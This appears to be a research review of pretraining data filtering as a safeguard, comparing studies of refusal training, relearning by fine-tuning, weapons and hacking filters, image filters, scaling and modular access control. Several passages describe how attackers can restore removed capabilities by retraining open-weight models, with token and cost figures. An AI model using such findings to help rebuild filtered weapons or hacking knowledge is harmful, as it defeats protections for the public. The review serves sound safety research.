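The same researchers trained each model to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. On new medical questions, the model with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Only this form of filtering helped the model learn refusals better. The model with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model, and the model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

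The researchers argue that this doesn't contradict the evidence that models trained on less abuse are worse at recognising it, because the two tasks differ. A model that has never trained on medical words can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. That doesn't work for abuse, because most of the words in an abusive message also appear in harmless text.

A further test supports this. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a whole subject, but would struggle to teach it to refuse only part of one.

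### Why estimates of durability differ so much

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia with the biology articles removed. The model needed 85 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered one. A stricter filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, raised this to 92 million. When RMU was used instead to suppress the material after training, 13 million tokens were enough.

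Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report that far less fine-tuning data was needed. They removed the fifth of the training text that a classifier ranked as most medical and trained a model with about a billion parameters on the rest. The model caught up with the unfiltered one after fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers.

Differences in the tests probably explain much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi trained the filtered model on medical papers and measured how well it predicted other medical papers. They compared its score with that of the unfiltered model without this extra training, so the filtered model could catch up partly by learning how these papers are written. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model had already learned how encyclopedia articles are written. EleutherAI tested whether the model could answer factual questions, which is closer to what an attacker would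 want from it.

Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to slow relearning. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on the filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the deleted medical documents. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, which is about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but only 0.01% of the number used in its pretraining. Its predictions of general text hardly changed, although it got somewhat worse at answering biology questions. A developer can therefore begin suppression during pretraining, using the deleted documents as examples of what not to learn.

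Filtering held up least well in models that process protein sequences instead of language. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not others. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even with the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker would not face the difficulty of collecting data, which EleutherAI relies on as an obstacle.

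### Two companies' filters

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe Anthropic's attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. On multiple-choice questions about such weapons, filtering lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the company reports this as a relative reduction of 33%:

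$$1-\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}=1-\frac{5.8}{8.7}\approx 0.33$$

Subtracting 25% is reasonable, because a model that knew nothing would get that score by guessing. The unfiltered model's lead over guessing was only 8.7 points, though, and each score has a margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are standard errors, the reduction is 33%, plus or minus five or six percentage points. By the same calculation, EleutherAI's two filters removed 42% and 50% of the lead on multiple choice, and all or most of it when the researchers scored the answers separately.

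Chen and colleagues at Anthropic left resistance to fine-tuning for later work, but they compared classifiers for filtering the training data. In a preliminary test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, was the most accurate at sorting artificial documents into harmful and harmless ones. It was too expensive to run on all the data, so the team used a much smaller classifier and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. With Sonnet added, the trained model's score on the weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. The team suspects that real web pages differed too much from the artificial documents. The small classifier worked better alone, and at the chosen threshold it caused no significant loss on the harmless tests.

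The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with a much more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. If the score is the share of tasks solved, the model failed twice as many tasks as it otherwise would have. It was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33%.

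### Knowledge, propensities and skills

EleutherAI proposes that filtering can durably protect against unwanted knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, but not against unwanted propensities. This would explain why filtering worked well against biology questions but offered little protection when EleutherAI retested the models from *Safety Pretraining*.

The medical experiments support the first half of the hypothesis. They also fit the second half, since models learned more easily to refuse medical questions after token removal, while Maini and colleagues' model became slightly worse at refusing after they deleted harmful text. Anthropic's result fits too, but only weakly. Under the hypothesis, filtering can work on knowledge, but a particular filter may not, and a reduction of a third could reflect a poor filter, a hard subject or a test on which scores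 had little room to fall.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to classify because hacking requires both precise knowledge, such as how a particular attack works, and the ability to read code, find mistakes and try again after a failure. A model can learn those abilities from ordinary programming data, which no company would want to delete. Hacking is therefore better described as a skill, and deleting documents about it may remove only what the model can't work out from the rest of its training data. *Beyond Safe Data* found the same limit for facts, as models inferred deleted statements about invented drugs from permitted ones.

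For propensities, the claim is true only in a narrow sense. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that filtering can make a model less inclined to write abuse. But filtering has done much less to stop people who were trying to get harmful answers, which is the kind of safeguard EleutherAI has in mind.

The evidence for the distinction also comes from different models. EleutherAI tested knowledge in models with 6.9 billion parameters and propensities in models with 1.7 billion. Another team had trained the smaller models with a different filter and then taught them to refuse. A fairer test would start with one model design and one dataset, filter a body of facts out of one model's data and a kind of behaviour out of another's, and attack both models in the same way.

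The durability of a filter probably depends less on whether the removed material counts as knowledge than on how hard that material is to replace. The protein models' task depended on specific data, and filtering worked as the hypothesis predicts, but retraining took little effort because the data were easy to get. Filtering should therefore last longest for facts that are rare, hard to infer from other text and hard for an attacker to find.

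### Sexual and violent imagery

Sexual and violent images resemble knowledge in that an image generator can fail to learn to draw them, as GLIDE (filtered) failed to learn to draw people. But they don't fit the rest of EleutherAI's definition, because they are neither precise nor confined to a small, separate part of the data. A model can learn about bodies from paintings and beach photographs, and about injuries from news reports, films and pictures of surgery, then combine what it has learned. This may be why Stable Diffusion 2.1 could still draw naked people after a filter had removed many of the explicit images.

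Image models also have propensities, such as adding nudity that nobody requested. Filtering helped more here than expected under the hypothesis. In the "body" test, the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 added nudity much less often than the unfiltered version 1.4. Nobody in that test was trying to make the model misbehave, so the result is weak evidence about resistance to attack.

Retraining has brought removed material back into image models, sometimes on purpose. Stability AI loosened its filter and retrained its model to make Stable Diffusion 2.1, and it reported better pictures of people. Sexual prompts did not produce inappropriate pictures more often. But a model relearns what is in the new data, and an attacker who wanted explicit pictures would train it on different images from those Stability AI used.

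Creţu and colleagues' child filter also lost most of its protection after fine-tuning. Their test with a new cartoon character suggests that a perfect filter would have done no better.

The difficulty of collecting data is unlikely to deter anyone from retraining a model on sexual or violent imagery, though EleutherAI hopes it will deter people from rebuilding knowledge of weapons. Anybody can recognise a bloody or pornographic picture, and the web is full of them, whereas choosing good papers on a dangerous branch of biology takes an expert. Filtering out such imagery is therefore much more useful in a closed-weight model than in an open-weight one. In an open-weight model, it still affects what people get if they use the model as released, but it can't do much to stop someone who is willing to retrain it.

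### Whether filtering still works in larger models

So far, filtering has reduced performance on the removed subjects more in larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects but stayed small on the rest. Their medical experiments and protein models showed the same trend.

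The gap widens with size because unfiltered models improve faster, even though filtered models also improve. On one of Maiwald and colleagues' tests, going from the smallest size to the largest helped the filtered model about a third as much as the unfiltered one. Kimi K3.1 Pro and its predecessor show how large the gains from general progress can be.

The trend could also reverse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable model will learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses, or from a handful supplied by a search tool. The controlled experiments described here cannot rule this out, because they all used models far smaller than the leading ones.

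Missed examples matter even in small models. When the medical researchers deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold to delete more text could compensate, but it made the models worse at everything else. Deleting more text harmed larger models less, because they learned more from the text that remained.

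Results also differ on whether larger filtered models are easier to retrain. In the medical experiments, larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining. In the protein experiments they needed more, because the filter had left a bigger gap to close. Some of the difference may be because larger medical models trained on more data than smaller ones, while the protein models all trained on the same amount.

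### What filtering costs the developer

Running the filter is cheap, but a developer who changes the filter has to retrain the model. EleutherAI did its pretraining runs under a $476,000 computing contract, and its models were much less capable than the leading ones. A company that wanted to offer one version to the public, another to virologists and a third to security researchers would have to pay for a full training run for each version.

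Roland and colleagues propose a way to get the same result with less compute. They add a small module to each layer of the model for every restricted subject. Text on that subject always trains its own module but only sometimes trains the shared weights. The developer can then switch modules on or off for different users. In an experiment with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, one training run gave roughly the same results as training five separately filtered models. With a module switched off, the model resisted a short fine-tuning attack of about 500,000 tokens roughly as well as a filtered model did.

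Shilov and colleagues also reserve part of the model for the unwanted subject, mainly to cope with labelling mistakes. Unlabelled text on that subject still tends to train the reserved part, so deleting that part removes some of what a filter would have missed. In the Wikipedia experiment, undoing the removal took as much fine-tuning as it did with the strict filter, and the model kept more of its other knowledge, but training needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. With either method, the developer has to delete the restricted parts before releasing the weights, because a complete copy would still contain everything the model learned.
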